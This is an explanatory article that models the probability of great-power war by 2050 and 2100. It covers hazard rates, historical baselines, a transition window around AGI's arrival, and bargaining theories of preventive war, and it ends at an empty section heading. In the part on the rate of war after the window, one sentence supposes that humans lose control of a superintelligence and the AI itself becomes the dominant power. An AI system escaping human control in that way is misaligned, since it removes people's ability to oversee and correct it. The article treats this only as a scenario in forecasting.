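# How estimates of great-power war depend on when AGI arrives and how fast it develops

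## War as a yearly rate, and what conditioning on AGI means

A great-power war is direct, large-scale fighting between two or more of the world's most powerful states. Estimates of the chance of another one differ widely, partly because they cover different periods. A war is more likely to occur within fifty years than within ten, so the chance has no single value until the forecaster specifies a period. Some forecasters think it also depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives and how fast AI progresses around that date, both of which are unknown.

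AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and its arrival date is when it first exists. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which could take months, years or decades. Some forecasters ask instead about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and on power is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. A single estimate of the chance of war by 2050 includes a war in 2029, before AGI, a war that AGI's approach provoked, and a war in 2045 in a world where AGI never came.

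The words "most powerful" and "large-scale" are also open to interpretation. In *Great power conflict*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Stephen Clare has in mind the United States, China, Russia and India. His forecast covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of those four countries on each side. The political scientist Jack Levy counted "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million population. A border war between China and India with 1,500 battle deaths in a year would count for Clare but fall far below Levy's threshold.

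### From a yearly rate to a probability

Models of this kind start from a hazard rate, which is the rate at which war breaks out at a given moment, given that it has not broken out yet, expressed per year. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, addressed whether decisions by national leaders can be described this way in a 2013 Popular Science interview, *Is War Really In Decline?* He compared the outbreak of war to a drinks machine that sometimes delivers and sometimes doesn't. The machine is entirely mechanical, but its output looks like chance to a customer who can't see the mechanism. On this view, a hazard rate reflects an outsider's ignorance of the causes of war and doesn't require leaders to decide at random.

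The step from rate to probability is short. Write h(t) for the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) for the probability that no war has broken out by then. Over a brief interval dt, peace survives if it had lasted until t and no war starts in the interval:

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t) dt)

So S shrinks at the rate h(t) × S(t). The solution is S(H) = exp(−cumulative hazard), where H is the end of the period and the cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up from now until H. The probability of at least one war is whatever remains:

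P(war by H) = 1 − exp(−cumulative hazard)

An illustrative baseline of 1% a year for the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 gives a cumulative hazard of 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, and so a probability of war of 1 − exp(−0.24) = 21.3%. Adding up the yearly figures gives 24%, which is too high because the risk in any later year counts only in possible histories that reach that year without a war. About 84% of histories reach the start of 2045 without one. The 24% is the expected number of outbreaks if wars could keep on starting, so a history with two wars counts twice.

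Adding up yearly rates causes only a small error when the rate is low and the period is short, but the error grows as either increases. A rate of 2% a year over 77 years adds up to 154%, more than any probability can be, while the formula gives 79%. Braumoeller and Clare use a slightly different version of the formula that treats each year as a separate draw. For the illustrative baseline, their version gives 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4%, and the difference is negligible.

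The formula depends only on the total hazard over the period, so the timing of the risk within the period doesn't change the final probability. Inverting the formula turns any published probability P into an average yearly rate, −ln(1 − P) divided by the number of years, which allows forecasts with different end dates to be compared.

### Where baseline rates come from

The baseline rate is the hazard rate outside the few years around AGI's arrival, when many models assume a higher one. Nearly everyone takes it from history. *An End to War?*, the Mershon Center's summary of Braumoeller's project, reports an average of two systemic wars per century over the past five centuries, or a 2% chance in any one year. Clare starts from the same figure, but it depends on whose list of wars is used. Levy's own list has ten general wars in 500 years, which also gives two per century. Levy also reviewed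 seven scholars' lists, one of which leaves out the Second World War, and 80,000 Hours puts their average at 1.5 per century. Clare thinks the choice makes little difference to his argument, though over 24 years the chance of war is 38% at the higher rate and 30% at the lower one.

A bigger worry is that the 2% rate is based on Levy's general wars, while Clare's forecast uses the lower threshold. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea until 1953, in a war that easily passes 1,000 battle deaths a year but is not one of the general wars. If wars like that count, the historical rate should be above 2%, and the current peace began in 1953 rather than 1945.

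A baseline can also be estimated from the sizes of past wars. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) analysed the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data, a standard academic list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars fit a constant yearly rate. The sizes fit a power law, a distribution in which most wars are small and a very few are enormous. Together these give a 43% chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, about 16.6 million. That is equivalent to a constant chance of roughly 0.56% a year. The figure covers any interstate war of that size, whether or not great powers fight in it.

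### Has the rate fallen since 1945?

Clare sets out two hypotheses. Under the constant-risk hypothesis, the rate is still 2% a year and the world has been fairly lucky. Under the falling-risk hypothesis, which he calls the durable peace, something changed after 1945 and the rate dropped. He assumes it fell by 80%, to 0.4% a year.

To weigh them, he asked what he would believe if he knew the arguments on each side but not how long the peace had lasted. He favored constant risk over falling risk, 65% to 35%, mostly because states still compete with no world government above them. He then updated on the 77 years from 1945 to 2022, which had a 21% chance of passing without a major war at the old rate and about a 73% chance at the lower one. Multiplying each chance by its starting weight, then rescaling so the results sum to 100%, gives 35% for constant risk and 65% for falling risk.

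Clare's forecast uses the same two rates. Over another 77 years, to 2100, constant risk implies a 79% chance of war and falling risk about 27%. With 35% weight on constant risk and 65% on falling risk, the average is 45%. If Clare had started with 80% on constant risk, the forecast would have been 55%, and with 40% it would have been 35%, a range he considers probably too narrow. He also put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10% by 2100, and the chance of a war that causes human extinction at about 1%. The extinction figure extrapolates the power law far beyond any recorded war. Clare has since written in 80,000 Hours that a similar extrapolation gives 1.5% for the next hundred years, which seems too high to him.

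The result is more sensitive to the 80% drop than to the starting weights. If the rate had only halved after 1945, to 1% a year, the same steps would give a 65% chance of war by 2100, above the top of Clare's range. A smaller drop raises the risk under the falling-risk hypothesis and also makes the long peace weaker evidence against the constant-risk hypothesis.

80,000 Hours gives a corresponding figure of 22% for 2050, assuming a constant yearly probability. A single constant rate that reaches 45% in 77 years would give just under 20% by the end of 2050. The result is 22% only if the two hypotheses are kept separate, each with its own constant rate. This puts a disproportionate share of the risk in the early decades, because war tends to come early in the futures with the 2% rate.

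Braumoeller argues that the peace since 1945 is too short to establish a trend. If the chance of a major war is 2% a year, 70 years without one has a probability of 24%, which is unremarkable. Researchers conventionally want a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and 0.98ⁿ does not drop below 0.05 until n reaches 149. He therefore puts the required period at about 150 years, which would end in the mid-2090s. A peace lasting to the end of 2026 would be 81 years long, which has a probability of 19% at the same rate. With 1.5 wars per century instead of two, the required period would be nearly 200 years.

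The record is too short either to prove that the risk of war fell or to rule it out. Those 81 years of peace have a probability of about 72% at Clare's lower rate, nearly four times the probability if the risk did not fall. This is evidence of a decline, but someone with a good reason to start at ten to one against a decline would still doubt it.

Clauset's test of war sizes has a similar limit. Large wars, which he defined as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He kept the years in which wars actually began and repeatedly redrew their sizes at random from the historical record. A stretch at least as quiet as the postwar one has a 62% chance of appearing in such a simulation. He estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about 100 years past 2003 before it could be distinguished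 from chance. Clauset concludes that any change in the process behind wars cannot have been dramatic, though he does not rule out a smaller one. This conclusion is weaker for great-power war, because only two of the roughly 50 interstate wars per century are between great powers, so their rate could fall by four-fifths with little effect on the total.

Braumoeller also studied conflict short of war, which provides more cases. He counted uses of force in which both sides fired, relative to the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he reported no downward trend over two centuries, apart from a drop of more than 50% at the end of the Cold War. The data begin just after the Napoleonic Wars with about twenty states, almost all European, and Braumoeller agreed that the early lists are too Eurocentric. If they leave out much of the nineteenth-century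 fighting outside Europe, they could hide a decline.

Other statisticians do find a break. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of battle deaths, where earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars, and found 1950 the most likely year for a change. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, describe an abrupt shift, after which the typical war killed fewer people and a war was less likely to become very large. They also tried adding the frequency in print of words such as "pacifist" as softer evidence. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) summarises earlier results, which are less consistent. One team could reject "no change" for some definitions of a large war, while a test that allowed a single break dated it to 1965.

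All of these tests concern how big wars get, but a model of great-power war needs the rate at which they start. Size affects that rate because a general war is usually a smaller war that grew and drew in more states. If wars now grow less, fewer of them reach Levy's threshold even if just as many begin. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) call claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller conflicts controversial, particularly for the postwar period.

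Because the statistics are so thin, much of the case for decline rests on explanations of why war would have become rarer. Nuclear weapons make war between countries that have them close to suicidal. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so a war would now interrupt far more trade. The share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10% in 1945 to about half, and democracies have almost never fought each other. Clare takes these explanations seriously but finds gaps in each. The Soviet Union was not a democracy, so the democratic peace cannot explain why the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers, and trade was at a record high just before the First World War. Deterrence is probably the strongest explanation, but it came close to failing on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace.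 Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it.

A modeller can therefore defend quite different baselines. The rates below all assume a constant hazard over the 24 years to the end of 2050.

| Basis for the rate | Rate per year | Chance of war in 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Two general wars per century | 2% | 38% |
| Average of the seven lists Levy reviewed | 1.5% | 30% |
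| Illustrative baseline | 1% | 21.3% |
| War as deadly as the Second World War (Clauset) | 0.56% | 13% |
| Clare's falling-risk hypothesis | 0.4% | 9% |

The 1% yearly rate is an invented example, but it is close to the 0.96% average implied by Clare's weights of 35% on a rate of 2% and 65% on a rate of 0.4%.

### Conditional and unconditional probability

These rates come from centuries without AGI. Clare's 45% is formally a forecast of war by 2100 whatever happens with AI, but because the calculation doesn't include AI, it is closer to a forecast for a world in which AI makes no difference to war. His own judgement, which also considers current tensions and the prospect of a race for AI, is that the chance of war by 2050 is about 30%, compared with 22% from the calculation.

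A conditional probability of war is the probability given that some stated thing is true, such as AGI by 2050. The unconditional probability averages over every possibility for AI, each weighted by its likelihood. The law of total probability connects them. With two branches:

P(war) = P(war | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(war | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of war by the end of 2050 is 33% if AGI arrives by then, because the rate rises for a few years around arrival, and 21.3% if it does not. Suppose also that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then. The unconditional probability of war is then 0.33 × 0.6 + 0.213 × 0.4, or 28.3%. Someone who accepts both war figures but gives AGI only a 20% chance gets 23.6%. These two overall forecasts of war differ by almost five points solely because of the disagreement about how likely AGI is to arrive by 2050.

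Readers can't recover the 33% from the 28.3% alone, because a forecaster who was certain AGI would arrive and thought it barely affected war could reach the same total. Most published crowd forecasts of world war are totals of this kind, so they already include whatever the forecasters believe about AI. The same law works with more branches, such as one for each combination of arrival date and takeoff speed, as long as the branches cover every case without overlapping and their weights add up to one.

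The chance of war given that AGI arrives is the chance of war in the futures where it arrives. It therefore also reflects anything else those futures have in common, such as the absence of an earlier war that would have delayed AGI. Estimating how much AGI itself changes the chance of war means comparing those futures with the same futures without AGI, which requires an argument about causes as well as conditional probabilities.

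## The transition window, when the rate of war is assumed to change

The simplest model of AGI's effect on war assumes a known arrival date and divides the future into three periods, each with a constant hazard rate. The baseline rate applies until shortly before AGI arrives. A different rate, usually higher, applies during a transition window around arrival. After that, the rate stays at a long-run level, which may differ from the baseline.

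Count time in years from the end of 2026 and let AGI arrive at time T. The window opens a years before T and closes c years after it. Write b for the baseline rate, w for the rate inside the window, p for the rate after it, and H for the end of the forecast period. If the whole window falls between now and H:

Cumulative hazard = b × (T − a) + w × (a + c) + p × (H − T − c)

In the illustrative example, the rate of war is 5% a year during the window, from two years before AGI arrives to two years after, and 1% a year at all other times. The four window years add 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 to the cumulative hazard, and the other twenty add 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The total is 0.40, so the probability of war by the end of 2050 is 1 − exp(−0.40) = 33.0%, compared with 21.3% without a window.

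In that calculation, the probability is 33.0% whenever AGI arrives between the end of 2028 and the end of 2048. The date makes no difference within that range because, if p equals b, delaying AGI by a year adds a baseline year before the window and removes an identical one after it. If AGI arrives earlier or later, part of the window falls outside the 24 years and the probability is lower.

The window adds an excess hazard equal to the increase in the annual rate of war times the window's length, here (0.05 − 0.01) × 4 = 0.16. A single year at 17% adds the same amount, (0.17 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.16, and so gives the same 33.0% risk of war by 2050. Someone who expects one very dangerous year can therefore agree about that risk with someone who expects four tense ones. In both cases, the window multiplies the chance of peace by exp(−0.16), or about 0.85, whatever the baseline rate.

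### When the window opens and closes

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is close to achieving it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging how likely that is, and warns that the race could raise the risk of military conflict in several ways.

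In the model, the baseline period covers most of the years when both states are still pursuing AGI. The transition window begins around the time one state is about to develop AGI and lasts for at least part of the period when only that state has it. If both states eventually have AGI, the long-run rate of war applies afterwards.

The argument for starting the window before AGI arrives is that rivals can see it coming. A state that expects to be at a rival's mercy later has a motive to start a preventive war, one meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* applies this argument to the United States and China. If either thinks the other is about to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human level, it may fear subjugation, and great powers with that fear have sometimes attacked.

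Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will give any country a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely. But an adversary might accept a risk of nuclear war if it believed, even mistakenly, that the United States was about to gain such an advantage and would use it to end the adversary's existence as a state.

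*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on which part of the process is most dangerous. Sarah Kreps puts most of the danger in a "pre-AGI zone", in which states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions and can easily miscalculate. On her account, most of the window lies before T. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer, and that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Miles Brundage thinks the racing itself is the problem, because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, the window has no clear start date, and the rate of war may already have risen, which would make a historical baseline too low for today.

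The window could also open late. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. They think the danger would be greatest if a rival's leading AIs were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI systems building better AI systems. This could happen after AGI arrives.

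There are signs that this complacency is already fading. CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The leaders of the two countries discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Greater awareness probably opens the window earlier, though working channels could make the window less dangerous.

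One analysis puts more of the risk of war after AGI arrives than before. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms, but relatively higher for a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than for a war to prevent one. The risk would then peak while one state has AGI and its rival is catching up, with the leader as the attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, likewise write that a country that briefly holds an overwhelming military advantage may want to use it before others get AGI too.

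Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks a "laggard state" might try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The rate w should count sabotage only if it escalates into a great-power war, so w could still be fairly low in a period with a lot of sabotage.

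It is less clear what would close the window. It might close when a second state gets AGI, when one state's lead becomes too large for anyone to contest, or when governments have adopted AI tools they trust to verify agreements. None of these events has to happen two years after AGI arrives, and the illustrative window is symmetrical only for simplicity.

### How high the rate might go

The 5% in the example is invented. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt makes an argument that gives some support for a figure well above the baseline, even for someone who has no idea whether AI makes war more or less likely. If an AI takeoff were as likely to cut the risk of all-out war to a tenth as to multiply it by ten, the cut would remove little risk, because the yearly risk is already fairly low, but the increase could be catastrophic.

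At the illustrative baseline rate of 1% a year, the chance of war over four years is 3.9%. A tenfold fall in the rate lowers that chance by 3.5 points, to 0.4%, while a tenfold rise increases it by 29 points, to 33.0%. If the two changes are equally likely, the chance of war over the four years is the average, 16.7%. The average of the two annual rates, 0.1% and 10%, is 5.05%, almost exactly the rate in the example.

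This result depends heavily on the factor of ten. If AI were equally likely to double the rate or halve it, the average would be 1.25% a year, only slightly above the 1% baseline. Uncertainty about a small rate tends to raise its average, but the argument doesn't establish how much uncertainty is reasonable. Cotton-Barratt offers the tenfold figures only as a rough starting point, then gives reasons to think a rise is more likely than a fall.

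His main reason is that once AI automates research, military technology changes faster, and some of the conditions that now keep the peace may disappear. One danger he sees is that war becomes the rational choice for some state, for example because a rival is about to become immune to retaliation. The other is that leaders fail to find a peaceful arrangement even though one is available. They may not understand what the latest systems can do, let alone next year's, and they have no similar period to learn from. Unsettlingly fast change could also strengthen national pride, leaving fewer outcomes that every side could accept.

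Cotton-Barratt thinks AI could also reduce the risk of war, but he expects the risk to rise before strong, trusted tools for reducing it exist. In the model, the risk therefore rises around takeoff and falls afterwards. His argument is about all-out war, which at present probably means nuclear war, so it doesn't directly give a rate for smaller wars between great powers.

Several writers give reasons to assume a low rate of war during the transition window. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear-armed, attacking the other over apparently harmless computing. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that analysts easily overstate first-mover advantages in war, because modern militaries adapt under competition and even a perfect intelligence would rarely find an easy strategic victory. The more policymakers agree with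 this, the less incentive they have to launch a preventive attack. Patell and Guest add that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Each of these doubts makes waiting more attractive to the adversary.

By contrast, Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI adds to the tension in a place where the United States and China might already fight. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A disarming first strike may not be technically feasible, but fear of one could still lead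 a state to attack.

Views on the likelihood of preventive conflict differ widely. Patell and Guest note that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors are at the high extreme, and Burdette and his co-authors at the low extreme. In the illustrative model, a rate of war of 2% a year during the transition window gives a 24.4% chance of war by the end of 2050, and a rate of 10% gives 45.1%. Someone who accepts that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms should probably choose a rate below 5%, unless they think accidents or a crisis over Taiwan would add much to the risk.

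The height also depends on what governments do. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is dangerous because states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. If states thought they could survive a rival's lead, they would have less reason to start a war over it, and w would be lower even with the same AGI arrival date.

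### The rate after the window

The examples so far assume that the rate of war returns to 1% after the window closes. If that assumption changes, the estimate again depends on when AGI arrives. The table gives illustrative chances of war by the end of 2050, with the rate still at 5% during the four-year window.

| Rate after the window | AGI arrives at the end of 2030 | AGI arrives at the end of 2044 |
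|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 19.7% | 30.2% |
| 1% a year | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 2% a year | 44.0% | 35.6% |

The formula produces this pattern because delaying AGI by a year replaces one year at the post-window rate, p, with one year at the pre-window rate, b, which changes the cumulative hazard by b − p. Early arrival therefore lowers the total risk if the world is safer after the window than before it, and raises the risk if the world is more dangerous. A higher rate of war during the window raises every figure but doesn't affect which arrival date is safer.

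The estimated chance of war can be lower with early AGI than with no AGI. Without AGI, the chance of war by the end of 2050 is 21.3%. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030 and permanent peace follows, it is 19.7%. The two chances are equal if AGI arrives at the end of 2032. If it arrives later, too few peaceful years remain before the end of 2050 to offset the added risk during the transition window.

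That result depends on stopping the count in 2050. Over a longer horizon, the long-run rate matters more and the window matters less. If AGI arrives at the end of 2044 and there is no risk after the window, the chance of war stays at 30.2% through 2100, compared with 52.3% for 74 years at the baseline rate. If the rate instead settles at 2% a year after the window, the chance reaches 76.3% by 2100.

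A rate near zero makes sense if one power comes to dominate. Goldstein and Salib consider a country whose AGI disables every other nuclear arsenal, letting it dictate terms to the rest of the world, demanding tribute or annexing territory. Great-power war would be almost impossible, since it requires at least two great powers, but the world could still be very bad to live in. Rendall and colleagues add that if humans lost control of a superintelligence, the dominant power might be the AI itself.

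It makes sense to assume that the rate of war will return to roughly its old baseline if nuclear deterrence survives. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI won't give any state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence. Both tasks are very complex, and nobody could test them under real conditions. A defender could also use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead.

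Goldstein and Salib are less certain, but they see similar obstacles. Nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards, and many sit on submarines whose noise travels poorly through churning seawater. They also point out that deterrence has limits. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and a country with AGI might fight and win many more proxy wars without much change in the risk of all-out war. The model's hazard rate would not count those wars unless one led the great powers to fight each other.

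The rate could also settle somewhat below the baseline. Rendall and colleagues mention several ways AGI might promote peace. Rapid growth could ease scarcity, AI could help monitor arms-control agreements, and states might become able to make commitments they cannot break.

A higher rate is a reasonable assumption if deterrence weakens but survives. States that feared for their arsenals might take measures that Goldstein and Salib call extraordinarily dangerous. They could spread launch authority among more people, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each of these measures would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. If deterrence is the main reason for any fall in the rate since 1945, losing it could return the rate to its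 historical 2%.

*Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), a Metaculus question, covers part of this. In late October 2025, the crowd forecast was 30%, from 34 forecasters. That is a small group, and the figure is more than a year old.

If deterrence fails because one country has disarmed all the others, the result may be domination and a rate of war near zero. The 30% therefore shouldn't be treated as the probability that the long-run rate doubles. With AGI at the end of 2030 and 70% weight on a return to the baseline, the illustrative chance of war by the end of 2050 is 29.0% if the remaining 30% all goes to domination, and 36.3% if it all goes to a 2% rate. The same forecast about deterrence can thus lower or raise the risk of war from 33.0%.

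### Short horizons

The window raises the risk of war proportionally more in a shorter forecast. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, the illustrative window covers every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. The chance of war by the end of 2030 is then 1 − exp(−0.20) = 18.1%, more than four and a half times the 3.9% chance without a window. Over 24 years, the same window raises the risk by only about half, because the other twenty years have the same rate of war with or without it.

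When AGI arrives also affects the chance of war by the end of 2030, in a way that it did not for 2050. If AGI arrives at the end of 2030, only the first half of the window falls before that date, and the chance of war is 11.3%. If it arrives at the end of 2031, the chance is 7.7%, and for arrival at the end of 2032 or later it returns to 3.9%. A forecaster who is sure that AGI will not exist by the end of 2030 might therefore still expect a higher risk of war by then, if rivals can see AGI coming.

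Where the window sits relative to AGI's arrival matters for the same reason. If the danger began only when AGI arrived and lasted four years, arrival at the end of 2028 would give an 11.3% chance of war by the end of 2030, down from 18.1%. Kreps places the danger before arrival, while Burdette and Demelash place more of it afterwards. Choosing between these accounts greatly changes any forecast for the next few years, but doesn't change the 2050 figure if the rate returns to baseline.

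### When arrival has no clear date

All of these calculations need a date for T, but there may not be one. Rendall and colleagues report that a few people think AGI has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes the threshold as "unknown, potentially unknowable". CNAS's four phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is "neither discrete nor observable". A government can't tell that its rival is about to reach AGI if nobody agrees on what the threshold is.

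An error of a few years in T does not matter for the estimated risk of war by 2050, as long as the whole window still falls within the period and the rate then returns to baseline. A more serious problem is that states respond to what they believe about a rival's AI. A false report of a breakthrough could start the window years before AGI exists, and a secret breakthrough might not start it at all. A modeller could instead start the window when rivals become alarmed, but that date is harder to forecast than a technical milestone.

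The sudden jump from 1% to 5% is also a simplification, since alarm would probably build up and fade. An illustrative rate that climbs steadily from 1% to 9% over two years and then falls back over the next two has the same excess hazard of 0.16, so the chance of war by the end of 2050 is still 33.0%. The shape does affect forecasts that end partway through the transition. With AGI at the end of 2031, the chance of war by the end of 2030 is 7.7% with the sudden jump and 5.8% with the gradual climb. A transition with no clear start might instead mean eight years at 3%, which also adds 0.16. If those eight years began at the end of 2026, the chance of war by the end of 2030 would be 11.3%.

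## How a shift in power could raise the rate of war

The window model assumes a higher rate of war without explaining it. The usual explanation is that one state expects to lose power and would rather fight while it still has a good chance of winning. But this doesn't explain why the two sides don't make a deal, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose two evenly matched states dispute a prize, such as influence over a region, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning what remains, so fighting is worth 40% of the prize to each. Any division that gives each state more than 40% is better for both than war.

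In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives private information as one of two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew far more than Russia's about how well the Japanese army could fight, and the Russians refused to compromise because they believed Japan wouldn't dare attack. Japan couldn't correct this belief without weakening its war plan, and the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts. A state with a secret AI capability would face much the same difficulty.

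The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but one of them will later have an incentive to break it, and nobody can enforce it. A rising state would promise to keep treating its rival generously if that prevented an attack today, but the rival knows that the rising state can demand more once it is stronger. On Fearon's account, the declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, even if it doesn't expect an invasion and understands its rival's motives perfectly.

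German leaders before the First World War feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because a stronger Russia would have pressed anyway. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though it didn't cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Similarly, a coming shift in power from AGI might raise the rate of war mainly by making leaders bolder in a crisis that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

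The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both mechanisms to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that they create a significant risk of war, and that the commitment problem contributes more to that risk.

### How large a shift it takes

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. How much power shifts at once therefore matters more than the total shift. A rising state can offset a gradual shift with small concessions each year, but a sudden shift may require more than it can concede in one year, and its rival won't believe promises about later years.

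A simple version shows how this works. Let the prize yield one unit of value a year, and let p now stand for the declining state's chance of winning a war this year. Next year its chance falls to p − Δ and stays there. War destroys a share c of the prize for good, and the winner keeps the rest. The discount factor δ is the weight leaders give to next year relative to this year. The whole stream of yearly prizes is worth 1/(1 − δ), so fighting now is worth:

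p(1 − c) / (1 − δ)

If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the entire prize, worth 1. From next year on, the rising state makes the demands, as in Fearon's model, and leaves its rival with exactly what a war would then be worth. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + δ(p − Δ)(1 − c) / (1 − δ)

The declining state fights if the first amount is greater than the second, which rearranges to:

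Δ > (1 − δ)(1 − p(1 − c)) / (δ(1 − c))

With illustrative values of δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.06/0.72, or about 0.083 a year. Fighting now is worth 4 units to the declining state. If its chance of winning is about to drop by 0.30, waiting is worth at most 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, so it attacks. If the same drop is spread evenly over ten years, waiting is worth up to 1 + 3.38 = 4.38 in the first year, so the rising state can keep the peace by giving up about 62% of that year's prize and less in each later year.

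This result depends heavily on who gets the gains from peace. In Powell's example of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. It therefore has more to gain from future peace, which raises the threshold to 0.333, so a loss of 0.30 in one year doesn't cause a war. In the example, the prize is worth 10 units and war is worth 4 to each side, which leaves a surplus of 2. A shift of 0.30 raises the value of war to the rising state from 4 now to 5.76 next year, after discounting, and this gain of 1.76 is just below the surplus.

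The table gives the threshold under both assumptions, with p = 0.5 throughout. An even chance of winning can't fall by more than 0.5, so no shift in power can reach a higher threshold.

| Share destroyed (c) | Discount factor (δ) | Rising state makes the demands | Declining state makes the offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.023 | 0.273 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.167 | no shift is enough |
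| 0.9 | 0.9 | no shift is enough | no shift is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.294 | no shift is enough |

A value of 0.9 for c represents something like a nuclear war. With δ = 0.9, fighting such a war is worth 0.5 units, while holding the whole prize for one year and then losing everything is worth 1, so even total defeat next year wouldn't justify an attack. This conclusion fails for leaders who care enough about the future. At δ = 0.97, if the rising state takes all the gains from peace, a loss of 0.294 in a year is enough to justify an attack. The model also treats destroying 90% of the prize as only nine times as bad as destroying 10%, which probably understates how much leaders want to avoid it.

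Patience also weakens the rule that slow shifts are safe. At δ = 0.97 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.023, so the ten-year decline, with its steady loss of 0.03 a year, now causes a war too. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, studied shifts that last for any number of periods and found that slow but persistent ones can cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. So even if a state has tolerated the first few years of a long decline, a modeller can't assume that the rest will pass without war.

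Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem. A state that holds back gives its rival the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If leaders are very patient and war destroys a fifth of the prize, no peaceful division is stable once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its rival does. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. Even in 1914, when European leaders had extreme views about the value of attacking first, they didn't reason that war was unavoidable whatever diplomats agreed. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

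### What the simple model leaves out

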